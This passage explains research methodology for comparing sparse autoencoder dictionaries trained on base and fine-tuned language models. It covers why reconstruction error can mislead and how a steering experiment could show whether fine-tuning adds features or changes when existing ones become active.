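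Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified dictionary that has no sparsity requirement. Rotating its directions within the space they span leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but a concept that was represented by one latent may now need several. Sparsity limits such rotations in a real dictionary, so the argument shows only that the two measures can diverge. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than those trained on base models, but the base dictionaries were far more useful for detecting AI-written text.

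A dictionary's contents also depend on how it was trained. Gupte and colleagues cite evidence that different random seeds produce different dictionaries, and that one latent can split into several or absorb part of another. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which base-model dictionaries trained on chat-focused data could approximate the refusal direction. A base-model dictionary may therefore lack a latent for a feature the model has, because of the dictionary's seed, training text or size.

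A stronger test would train several dictionaries of different sizes on each model, using the same mixture of ordinary and fine-tuning text. If a latent appeared repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's dictionaries but never in the base model's, the researcher could add its direction to the base model's activations. If the base model then showed the fine-tuned behavior, its later layers could already use that direction, and fine-tuning had probably changed when the direction became active. If adding the direction had no effect, a new feature would be more likely, although fine-tuning could also have changed the later layers that use the direction.
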